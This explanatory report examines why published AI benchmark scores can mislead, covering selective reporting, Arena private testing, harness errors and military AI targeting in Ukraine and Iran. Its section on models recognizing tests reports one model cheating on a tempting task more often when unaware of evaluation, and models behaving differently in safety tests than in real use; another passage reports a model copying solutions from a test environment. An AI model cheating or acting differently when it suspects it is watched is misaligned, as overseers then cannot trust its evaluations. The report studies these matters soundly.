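If a model has a probability of p = 0.6 of success on each of k = 5 independent attempts, it has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once and an 8 percent chance of succeeding every time. The first figure applies to a programmer who can run five versions and keep one that works, and the second to a company that uses the system for five customers and needs all five answers to be right. A developer could truthfully publish 99, 60 or 8 percent for the same model, depending on how it counts success.

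The formulas assume that every task is equally hard, which is seldom true. If GPT-5.4 had a 46 percent chance on each of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, ten separate tries would have solved 99.8 percent of them. The actual figure was 75, so there must have been many tasks on which it had little chance without feedback. Three imaginary sets of tasks, all with the same average, show how much this matters:

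| Chance of success on each task | One try | At least once in five | All five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every task | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 20% on the other half | 60% | 84% | 50% |
| 100% on six tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A buyer would much prefer the model in the last row, because its failures are predictable and its successes need no checking. But a buyer can't tell it apart from the model in the first row using a score from one try per task. Testers can show the difference by running every task several times and publishing how often the model succeeds at each one.

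#### Missing details and testers' mistakes

Published scores often leave out the details a reader would need to make such adjustments. In September 2026, companies' published scores suggested that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was better than GPT-6 at coding as an agent, and that Claude Fable 5.1 was far behind both. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, doubted the comparison because such scores usually come with very little information about the harness, the prompts or how the testers sampled answers.

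A harness can also make a model look worse than it is. Agarwal and colleagues found ten measurement mistakes in their own work, each leading them to a confident but wrong conclusion. Two of these mistakes hid real successes. In one case, they gave the model's program and the reference program different random starting values, so three correct convolution kernels appeared wrong. They caught four of the ten mistakes by running a kernel they knew was good through the whole process.

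### Code tested outside its program

Zeng and colleagues describe an AI-written convolution kernel for an image-recognition model. The kernel was much faster than the original code when tested separately, but it slowed down the full model when they installed it because of the GPU's memory cache.

A cache is a small, fast memory next to the processor that holds recently used data. In the separate test, the researchers ran the kernel on newly created random numbers, which the GPU had to fetch from its slower main memory (a "cold" cache). In the full model, the preceding layer had just produced the kernel's input, so much of it was already in the cache (a "warm" cache). The AI had improved how the kernel fetched data, but with a warm cache the kernel had little data to fetch from main memory.

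This can turn a gain into a loss. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the original code needs 6 microseconds to calculate and 10 to fetch its data from main memory, while the new code needs 8 and 4. On a cold cache, the new code takes 12 microseconds and the original takes 16, so the new code takes a quarter less time. If the data are already in the cache, fetching takes almost no time, so the new code takes about 8 microseconds and the original about 6, which makes the new code take a third longer.

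Separate tests can also hide errors. If a kernel reads past the end of its own data in a small test, the neighboring memory usually belongs to the same program, so the kernel gets a meaningless value and continues, and the final output may still be correct. In the full model, the same mistake can crash the program. Other kernels speed up only the stage in which a language model processes the user's prompt, not the stage in which it generates the answer.

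Zeng and colleagues do not report how often any of this happens, and the convolution is a single example. Their remedy was to install each promising kernel in the full model and keep it only if the whole model ran faster and still gave correct results. With this rule, all ten language models they tried ran faster, with speedups of 1.24 to 32.79 times depending on the model and the GPU.

These gains are much larger than the 1 percent that Agarwal and colleagues projected for language models, mainly because the two groups used different baselines. Zeng and colleagues compared their results with PyTorch, a standard AI programming library, in its basic mode. Agarwal and colleagues counted a kernel as faster only if it beat the best of several optimized versions, and they projected the effect on the full model without installing anything. A company that has never optimized its software could expect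 gains closer to those of Zeng and colleagues, while one that already uses expert-written kernels could expect gains closer to 1 percent.

Removing the context can also make a system look worse. GPT-5.6's best result on the recommender problems was a kernel that ran 6.9 times as fast as the standard code because it looked up entries in eight tables at once and wrote them out together. The model could not have combined the lookups if the test had presented each one as a separate task.

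### Long jobs

A score of 95 percent on single steps may be accurate and still greatly overstate how many jobs a system will finish. The earlier figure of 36 percent for a 20-step job is based on the assumptions that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the job.

The calculation changes if the system can notice and repair its errors. If it does so with probability r, the chance of getting through a step is:

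p + (1 − p) × r

A system that gets 95 percent of steps right on the first try (p = 0.95) and repairs half its errors completes 97.5 percent of steps and 60 percent of 20-step jobs. If it repairs four in five errors, it completes 82 percent of those jobs, the same as a system that makes a fifth as many errors and repairs none. A test that allows no corrections would therefore underrate a system that is good at repairing its errors.

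Errors may also cluster in certain jobs. Suppose the system is 99 percent reliable per step on the easy half of jobs and 91 percent on the hard half. The average is still 95 percent, but the system finishes 48 percent of jobs instead of 36, because the errors fall mostly on jobs that would have failed anyway.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems still had difficulty recovering from basic errors in longer workflows. Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that recovery depends heavily on whether something points out the error. GPT-5.4 failed 54 tasks on the first try, but fixed all of them within ten rounds when it could see what had gone wrong. An error that produces no warning, such as a misread instruction, is much harder to catch.

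Later evidence does not fit the simple version of this calculation. On the Remote Labor Index, the test built from paid freelance projects, the models' success rate did not fall as projects grew longer. It should have fallen steeply if each additional hour had brought the same independent risk of failure. Perhaps the models recovered from most of their errors, or perhaps the time a person needs does not reliably predict how many steps a model takes. In either case, multiplying a per-step score by itself shows only how failures could accumulate, so a buyer who wants to know how many jobs a system will finish has to test it on whole jobs.

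### Models that recognize a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examines leading models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers models that recognize a test, among other problems. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

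In Anthropic's audits, a judge found that Mythos 5.2 had internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic published little about whether this made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

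A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in 34 percent of runs on a task designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour" cut the rate to 7 percent. The same line cut the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and this comparison used a single task, so the exact numbers may not replicate. If the pattern is real, a safety test that Fable 5.2 recognizes as a test will make it look more honest than it is.

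OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction, with all six models they studied doing worse in safety tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compares the models' decisions in similar situations in both settings, such as when they met a warning or a restriction. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. However, correctly describing the test's purpose moved the results substantially in one direction, and a false description moved them in the other.

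The two findings may be compatible. The line that peralice added told Fable 5.2 both that there was a benchmark and what it measured, so the line may have worked by revealing the purpose. If so, a model will tend to do better on a test than in real use when it guesses the test's purpose correctly, and may do worse when it guesses wrong. Both experiments concern safety and honesty, so they don't show how much the same effect changes scores for ordinary work such as repairing programs.

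## How do reporting incentives raise published AI scores?

When outsiders rerun a benchmark, they tend to get a lower score than the developer published. In the largest comparison, of 194 pairs of scores, the average difference was 5 percentage points. Developers can produce a gap of that size without falsifying anything, because they often run the test themselves and choose which results to publish. They also have a reason to favor high scores, which win them customers. Bomber commanders and weapons manufacturers had similar reasons to favor good news.

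Readers usually can't check a published score against one from another party. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2 percent of model-benchmark combinations. Results reported only by the developer were most common for AI agents, at 15.1 percent, and rare for safety tests, at 0.8 percent.

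### Picking the best of several results

Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model that are all equally good, tests each one once, and publishes the highest score. Each score equals the true score plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The errors cancel out over the ten versions, but the version with the highest score has probably been lucky. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the published score is too high on average by:

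inflation = c(N) × σ

Here c(N) is the average value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten versions it is about 1.54. The same formula applies to a developer who runs one model N times and keeps the best run.

*HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well models operate particle physics software, ran ten models five times each. The standard deviation of a model's score across runs averaged 1.26 points, which is a realistic value for σ.

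| Versions tested | c(N) | Inflation in points, if σ = 1.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.8 |

If a developer tests ten versions of a model, each with a true score of 70 percent, and publishes only the highest result, the published score would be about 72 percent. Testing 50 versions instead of ten would add less than one more percentage point.

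A benchmark is also only a sample of possible tasks, which adds a larger error. With 500 tasks and a 60 percent success rate, σ is about 2.2 points, and independent errors would inflate the best of ten scores by 3.4 points. But versions of the same model share much of this error, because tasks that suit one will suit the others. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.8 would reduce it from 3.4 points to 1.5.

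In practice the versions differ in quality, so the one with the highest score also tends to be a better model. If true scores vary across versions with standard deviation τ, and noise in the measured scores has standard deviation σ, luck accounts for σ² ÷ (σ² + τ²) of the top-scoring version's lead over the average version. When τ equals σ, luck accounts for half the lead.

A leaderboard also inflates the top score even if every developer submits a single honest result, because lucky entries rise to the top. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this inflation by repeatedly drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks and ranking the models again. On SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, two of 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2 percent, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. The top score had risen 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases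 were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

A partial rerun of *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests whether office agents stay within their authority, moved overall scores by at most 1.33 points, but that was enough to swap the top two models. Errors of this size matter mainly when a buyer is choosing between close rivals.

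### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators convert the votes into ratings, R, on a scale like the one chess players use:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of votes, and a lead of 10 points means winning just over 51 percent.

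*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many unreleased versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and published only the score of the one they preferred. From a sample of votes between January and March 2025, the study identified 27 private models from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had 43 when the separate leaderboard for questions about images was included, and academic laboratories had none.

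#### How much did it help?

Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit by simulation. In the body of their paper, testing 20 versions raises the best score by about 50 points, but a summary box gives about 100 points for only 10 versions. By the formula above, the first result implies a σ of 27 points and the second a σ of 65. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily and that it determined the answer. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which implies a σ of about 5.

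Arena's figure is a reasonable estimate of the gain from luck alone. A rating based on 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 6 points. The versions in Singh and colleagues' simulation seem to have also differed in true skill, so some of the larger gain they found would be real improvement. Arena defends itself on the same grounds in its reply, arguing that helping developers find their best model is part of a good benchmark's purpose.

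The researchers also tried it on the live site. They entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, as each rating was uncertain by about 20 points either way. But a developer who may keep the higher of two ratings benefits from such chance differences. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so some of it probably reflected a real difference between the versions.

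Private testing also gives developers more of the users' requests, which they can train on. Singh and colleagues trained three otherwise similar models with different shares of Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests from the site, the model trained without Arena data won 23.5 percent of comparisons against a fixed opponent, and the model whose training mix was 70 percent Arena data won 49.9 percent. On a general knowledge test, the score fell from 66.5 to 65.9 percent. The experiment shows that a model can get much better at one test without improving on another. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so how much the live rating would rise remains unknown.

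Both sides had a stake in the dispute. As they disclosed, most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They called private testing of many versions an undisclosed policy, while Arena said its rules had been public since March 2024. Willison (2024) quotes an April 2024 passage from Arena's operators that allows developers to test unreleased models anonymously but does not mention testing several and publishing one. After the dispute, Arena promised to state explicitly that developers could test multiple versions.

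#### Llama 4 and the rules since

People could not download the Meta model that had earned the score. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, an "experimental" version ranked second, and users noticed that the public release lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to voters.

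Developers that use Arena for an early public release must now confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one they will release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also says that once testing of a public model begins, it cannot be stopped and the score will be published. A model that the developer tested privately gets a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on it after release.

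New votes reduce the inflation because a model that was lucky in its early votes is no more likely than any other to be lucky in later ones. If Arena pools the old and new votes, a score inflated by 11 points after 3,000 votes is still inflated by about 7 after another 2,000, but the inflation disappears at once if Arena counts only the new votes.

Singh and colleagues mainly wanted Arena to publish the score of every version tested and to cap the number of private versions, for example at three at a time. Arena adopted neither reform. Developers may still test many versions and receive the results privately.

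### Comparison tables

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it could choose between two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. According to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), the organization behind the benchmark measured 99.9 percent with a particularly powerful harness and 63 percent with its standard one. OpenAI's announcement gave 99.99 percent, with a disclaimer that its scores were the maximum at any level of effort.

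OpenAI also changed some figures after publishing the page. The score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a mathematics benchmark went from 87.8 percent to 78 and then to 83, while Astra's stayed at 97.6. Astra's hallucination rate fell from 4.2 percent to 2 and then returned to 4.2. Two Claude models' scores on a health benchmark went up. OpenAI said it was correcting the numbers to give its best estimates, and that most evaluations vary by a few points. For a few hours, readers saw Astra with a much larger lead over Fable than the page showed the next day, though the changes don't prove deliberate bias.

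A table of accurate scores can still mislead if the models were tested under different conditions. In the kernel-writing experiment, for example, GPT-5.4 scored 17 points below Claude Sonnet 4.6 when both had one try. Comparing GPT-5.4's score with feedback to Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from one try would instead show GPT-5.4 ahead by 37 points. Running every model under the same conditions avoids this problem. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) had AI models examine 40 technical reports on openly available language models, with a script checking their quotations. Only 8 of the reports described rerunning the competing models under one setup.

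Leaving out unfavorable benchmarks has much the same effect as leaving out unlucky versions. Suppose two models are equally good, and a developer compares them on 20 benchmarks with an error of 1.26 points in each score. Its own model will lead on about ten, by an average of 1.4 points, and a table of only those ten will make its model look consistently better. Cases are hard to document because outsiders cannot see unpublished results. For example, Mistral published no score for its Mistral Large 2407 model on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but that does not show that it ran the test and hid a bad score.

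Developers sometimes disclose the tasks they drop. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it reported a score of 54.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified after excluding 23 of the 500 tasks because their solutions would not run on its systems. It also said that counting those tasks as failures would lower the score to 52.1 percent. Readers could therefore decide whether to count the excluded tasks, which they can rarely do when a company quotes only the percentage.

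Vendors have even more freedom with productivity claims, because no standard test defines what they must measure. For example, Microsoft's claim that its AI scribe saves five minutes may have included time saved on tasks other than note-writing.

### Who pays for evaluation?

A developer may also fund the test on which it reports a score. In January 2025 Epoch AI drew criticism because it had not disclosed that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, until after OpenAI announced the results of its o3 model. Many academics who had contributed to FrontierMath had not known of OpenAI's involvement, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. OpenAI had claimed a score above 25 percent, whereas Epoch later measured about 10 percent for the released model. That model differed from the one OpenAI had first tested, and the harness and computing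 budget may have differed too, so the gap is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But outsiders would have found the original score easier to trust if they had known about the funding from the start.

Developers end up paying for tests partly because few others will. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that a good benchmark is a public good: one buyer's use of the results takes nothing away from another's, and people who did not pay still benefit. Suppose a test costs $2 million and saves each of 500 companies $10,000 by steering them away from the wrong product. It is worth $5 million in total, but no single company has a reason to fund it. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a producer who captures only a fraction α of the benefit stops spending when:

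α × marginal benefit = marginal cost

For society, testing is worth continuing until its full marginal benefit equals its marginal cost. That cost rises as models improve, because only difficult questions still separate the best ones, and few experts can write them. On micro1, a platform that hires professionals to train and evaluate AI, the pay premium over people's main jobs was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. Since micro1 sells this kind of labor, it benefits from the idea that such experts are scarce. The pay data also show only that their work is expensive, not how much more testing society needs.

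Companies will pay for evaluation that helps them improve their own products, but their spending does not necessarily give the public better comparisons. Arena began selling detailed performance analysis in September 2025, and The Next Web (2026) reports that annualized revenue from the service reached $30 million by December and had more than tripled by the following June. Arena's customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*), so it earns money from companies whose models it ranks. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its data, which makes it easier for outsiders to check for favoritism.

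### How much lower are independent scores?

Epoch AI compared published scores for eight models on GPQA Diamond with its own results. Seven of the published scores came from the developers. Six of those were higher than Epoch's, by up to 2.8 points, and the average difference across the seven was 1.1 points. None of the individual differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement was rare. But Epoch's own scores had standard errors of 2 to 3 points, so it could easily have missed a small bias. Even the average difference has a margin of error of about two points either way, so it is consistent with anything from slight understatement to an inflation of 3 points.

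The larger comparison, *Close, But How Close?* (2026), comes from SPAR, a fellowship program for AI safety research. It covers 194 pairs of scores, each with one score from the developer and one from an outside evaluator for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95 percent confidence interval, 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

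The average gap of 5.0 points may be larger than the usual gap. SPAR's *How We Built This* describes one gap of 0.2 points as typical, which is hard to reconcile with that average unless a minority of large gaps pulls it up. The project also used an AI model to match model and benchmark names across sources, and an audit of the project listed 27 problems with its methods.

Outside testers can also get scores that are too low. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that many models' scores jumped after Epoch improved its own test setup. Some of SPAR's 5 points may therefore reflect outside testers' weaker setups.

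Readers usually lack the information to tell which explanation applies. Reuel and colleagues found that scores from different organizations differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold in 94 of 181 groups of comparable results. Developers and outsiders had both reported scores for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. For these, developers disclosed none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and outsiders disclosed an average of 16.6 percent of them.

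Even a 5-point inflation is much smaller than the gap of more than 60 points between Claude Fable 5's scores on public office tasks and on freelance projects, so selective reporting probably explains less of the gap between tests and real work than the choice of tasks does.

### Pressure to report accurately

Rivals and users often check surprising results quickly. IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, an outside developer found that the test environment contained the programs' full revision history, including later repairs, and that the model had copied solutions from it. By then the result had attracted a lot of attention. Corrections may also reach fewer people than the original claims. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* notes that independent reruns by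 Epoch and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis are not the most cited figures.

Developers also publish findings that make their own scores look less reliable. According to Kili Technology, Meta disclosed in an April 2026 safety report that its Muse Spark model's output identified a probable test in 19.8 percent of samples from public benchmarks, compared with 2.0 percent on Meta's internal tests. OpenAI published the faults it found in SWE-bench Verified. Such disclosures may help a company's reputation, but they also give outsiders evidence to challenge its published scores.

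Large purchasers can run their own trials, as the University of California, Los Angeles, did with AI scribes. A purchaser that commits in advance to an outcome measure and to counting every user leaves the vendor little room to select a favorable result. A small clinic would find it hard to run such a trial, so it depends on larger hospitals to publish their results.

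## What is known about military AI outside the test range?

In 2021 a US Air Force general described a trial in which an experimental AI program for recognizing missiles was right only about 25 percent of the time, though its confidence score was 90 percent. The trial did not take place in combat. Such figures are still rarely made public, although the United States has since used AI to help find targets in Ukraine and Iran. Most of what outsiders know about those wars comes from journalists, companies that sell the systems, and the governments doing the fighting.

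### The Air Force trial

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports an account of a targeting program by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer. The program did well when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile and the sensor viewed the ground obliquely. It failed when testers gave it data from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down for several missiles. Simpson attributed the failure to the training data rather than the algorithm.

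This was a severe case of distribution shift, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so we can't tell from Simpson's account which change caused the poor result. He gave no accuracy figure for the original view. He also didn't make clear whether 25 percent was the share of missiles the program found or the share of its detections that were correct. Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25 percent "in real conditions", which makes the test sound more like combat than it was.

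The high confidence made these errors more dangerous than plain misses. Operators can use a confidence rating to decide what to check, as long as about 90 percent of the detections rated at 90 percent are correct. If Simpson's 25 percent is the share of detections that were correct, an operator who trusted the rating would have expected 10 errors in every 100 detections and got 75. A rule to double-check everything rated below 80 percent might have caught hardly any of the errors.

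Overconfidence does further harm when software combines several sources. If a missile is as likely as not to be there at the outset, and two sources make independent errors, then:

combined odds = odds from the program × odds from the second source

If a second sensor gives odds of 3 to 1 against a missile, the operator has to combine that reading with the program's 90 percent, which is odds of 9 to 1 in favor. The combined odds are 3 to 1 in favor, or 75 percent. Using the program's true record of 25 percent instead, the combined odds are 9 to 1 against, or 10 percent. The program's overconfident report outweighs a sensor reading that was probably right. Without that report, the operator would still have had the second sensor's reading.

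### Project Maven and human analysts

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have AI pick out objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, made mainly by the software company Palantir. The system puts drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and other data on one map and helps staff choose targets. The project's budget is classified, and the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Much of the public record comes from Manson's book.

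Accounts conflict on how accurate Maven was early on. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports about 80 percent accuracy for people, vehicles and buildings a week into combat trials. But Manson's book describes special operators in Somalia who found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found that it sometimes helped, but more than half of its detections were wrong.

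Both accounts could be true. Suppose one object in ten is of the kind the operators want, and the software classifies 80 percent of objects correctly, whether or not they are of that kind. Among 1,000 objects, it would correctly flag 80 of the 100 they want and wrongly flag 180 of the other 900, so 69 percent of its alerts would be wrong. Epic's second sepsis model had the same problem with false alarms.

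The most direct comparison with people comes from a Bloomberg report that *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarizes. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, while human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps were right 84 percent of the time. The two might do better together. If analysts miss 16 objects in 100 and Maven finds 60 percent of those, together they find about 94. That assumes the objects people miss are no harder than usual for the software, which may be too generous, though Manson describes a raid in which an algorithm noticed someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Analysts would also spend time rejecting Maven's false alarms, and the summary gives no rate for those.

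Maven was trained mostly on images of deserts and did worse elsewhere. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that Maven's success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines.

| Accuracy | Setting | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About 80% | First week of combat trials | Press report |
| Fewer than half of detections correct | Somalia | Journalist's book |
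| 70%, falling to 30% | Afghanistan, then the Philippines | Journalist's book |
| About 60%, against 84% for human analysts | Tests | Press report, second-hand |

Snow also caused problems when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recalls that the algorithms were not adapted to snow or to tanks. They also had trouble with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. The Americans gathered more satellite images, had contractors retrain the algorithms overnight, and began finding Russian armor on the road to Kyiv. Neither the interview nor the reviews gives an accuracy figure for snow, before or after the retraining.

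The 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians by May, and it sent 267 on its busiest day. This is good evidence that soldiers found the system useful, but weak evidence that it was accurate, because the count includes every location sent, whether or not it proved to be a real target.

Official claims are more favorable but harder to check. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs part of the project. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists several objectives that Maven has helped with, including improving its models until they "meet or exceed" human performance. The wording leaves open whether they have reached that level. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a case study from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, reports that units using Maven in exercises matched the best recent artillery efficiency with nearly 2,000 fewer soldiers.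 The reported saving in staff doesn't show how often the targets were right.

### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so a drone that could finish an attack by itself would be valuable. In the fall of 2023 each side boasted of small drones that used AI to home in on targets, a version of the Lancet for Russia and the Saker Scout for Ukraine. Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't* reported in early 2024 that neither seemed to have made a measurable difference after more than four months at the front. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, called the Lancet's advertised abilities unverified and said Russian weapons often performed much worse than their makers claimed.

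One sign of trouble came from Russian videos posted online, which had often shown a box around the target and a "target locked" message. In February 2024 the journalist David Hambling noticed that both were missing from about two weeks of new clips, and concluded that the Russians had withdrawn the software. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, thought this was probably right but doubted that anyone could confirm it independently. The clips also can't be used to calculate a hit rate, because whoever posts them can leave out the misses.

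More recent accounts are more positive. The defense analyst John Arquilla writes in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that Ukrainian operators often guide several drones into the battle area, pick targets, and let AI take over for the final approach. The software also takes over when jamming cuts the link. Arquilla credits these drones with helping to hold back Russian troops, but he gives no hit rate. Every Ukrainian manufacturer that spoke to Military Times said it left the final decision to strike to a human operator. These accounts are compatible if the operator chooses the target and the software steers the last stretch.

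Even poor guidance software could help an army that faces heavy jamming. Kott argued that a 20 percent success rate would often be good enough. In a made-up example, jamming cuts the link to 60 of 100 drones, and pilots hit with half of the other 40, for 20 hits. If AI guides a fifth of the jammed drones to their targets, the total rises to 32. The software would raise the number of hits by 60 percent, even though it would look like a failure if its 20 percent hit rate were compared with the pilots' 50 percent.

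The United States has struggled with the same technology. Manson reports that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on American attack drones. Engineers adapted Maven's algorithms to recognize Chinese warships. The algorithms sometimes recognized them, but they arrived late and were hard to fit onto many types of drone. Some manufacturers said their own algorithms were fine and they did not need Maven's.

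### Choosing targets in Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, publicly confirmed in March that his staff were using a variety of AI tools.

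Accounts differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" and works with Maven to identify points of interest. Manson also describes Claude as a way to speed up the process. The 1,000 targets may therefore have been the output of the whole system rather than of Claude alone.

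None of these numbers measures accuracy. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, as saying that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers.

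### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 people killed, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave a total of 182, according to Egypt Independent. The missiles apparently hit the place that planners had chosen, as happened with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

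Most accounts agree that outdated American records still listed the site as a military facility. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that an error on the target list was the probable cause. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

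AI's role in the strike on a school in Iran is disputed. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former military officials and other unnamed sources blamed people. They thought the site came from a list that staff had compiled over decades, and that AI was mostly for finding unknown or moving targets. Albergotti suggests that software might even have prevented the strike, since an internet search could have turned up the school.

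Bloomberg's later investigation attributed a larger role to Maven. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had included the mislabeled site in its recommendations for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff had trusted the recommendations too much, and that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

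Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight on whether Maven recommended the school, because they had worked on the review and spoke months later. If they are right, AI was part of the process that led to the strike but did not necessarily cause it. Records already listed the site as a military facility, and commanders might have attacked it without Maven. To settle this, investigators would have to show how the site reached the final list and whether staff would have checked it more carefully if a person had proposed it. Arquilla blames AI's use of old data but names no source.

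The Pentagon could have clarified this months ago. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. Investigators sent findings to Central Command in April, and lawmakers demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By late November the Pentagon had still not published them.

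### The missing denominators

To calculate Maven's error rate in Iran, an outsider would need to know how many sites it recommended, how many of those the staff rejected, and how many of the sites American forces struck were not valid targets. Comparing Maven fairly with staff working without it would also require the same numbers for the sites they found. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that even the number of strikes Maven aided in the earlier wars in Iraq and Syria remains classified.

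Casualty counts can't show how well military AI performs in the field. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey cite the monitoring group Airwars, which counted nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days. Dividing that by the 13,000 American targets would not give a reliable rate, because Israel was bombing Iran too. Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven arrived there in December 2017, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. But the timing alone doesn't show how much of the increase, if any, was due to the software rather than to other changes in the campaign.

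A more accurate system can still produce more wrong strikes if it lets staff strike more targets. If staff choose 4,000 targets and 2 percent are wrong, there are 80 mistakes. If software cuts the error rate to 1 percent but lets them strike 12,000 targets, there are 120. Supporters who claimed better precision and critics who pointed to more mistakes would both be right.

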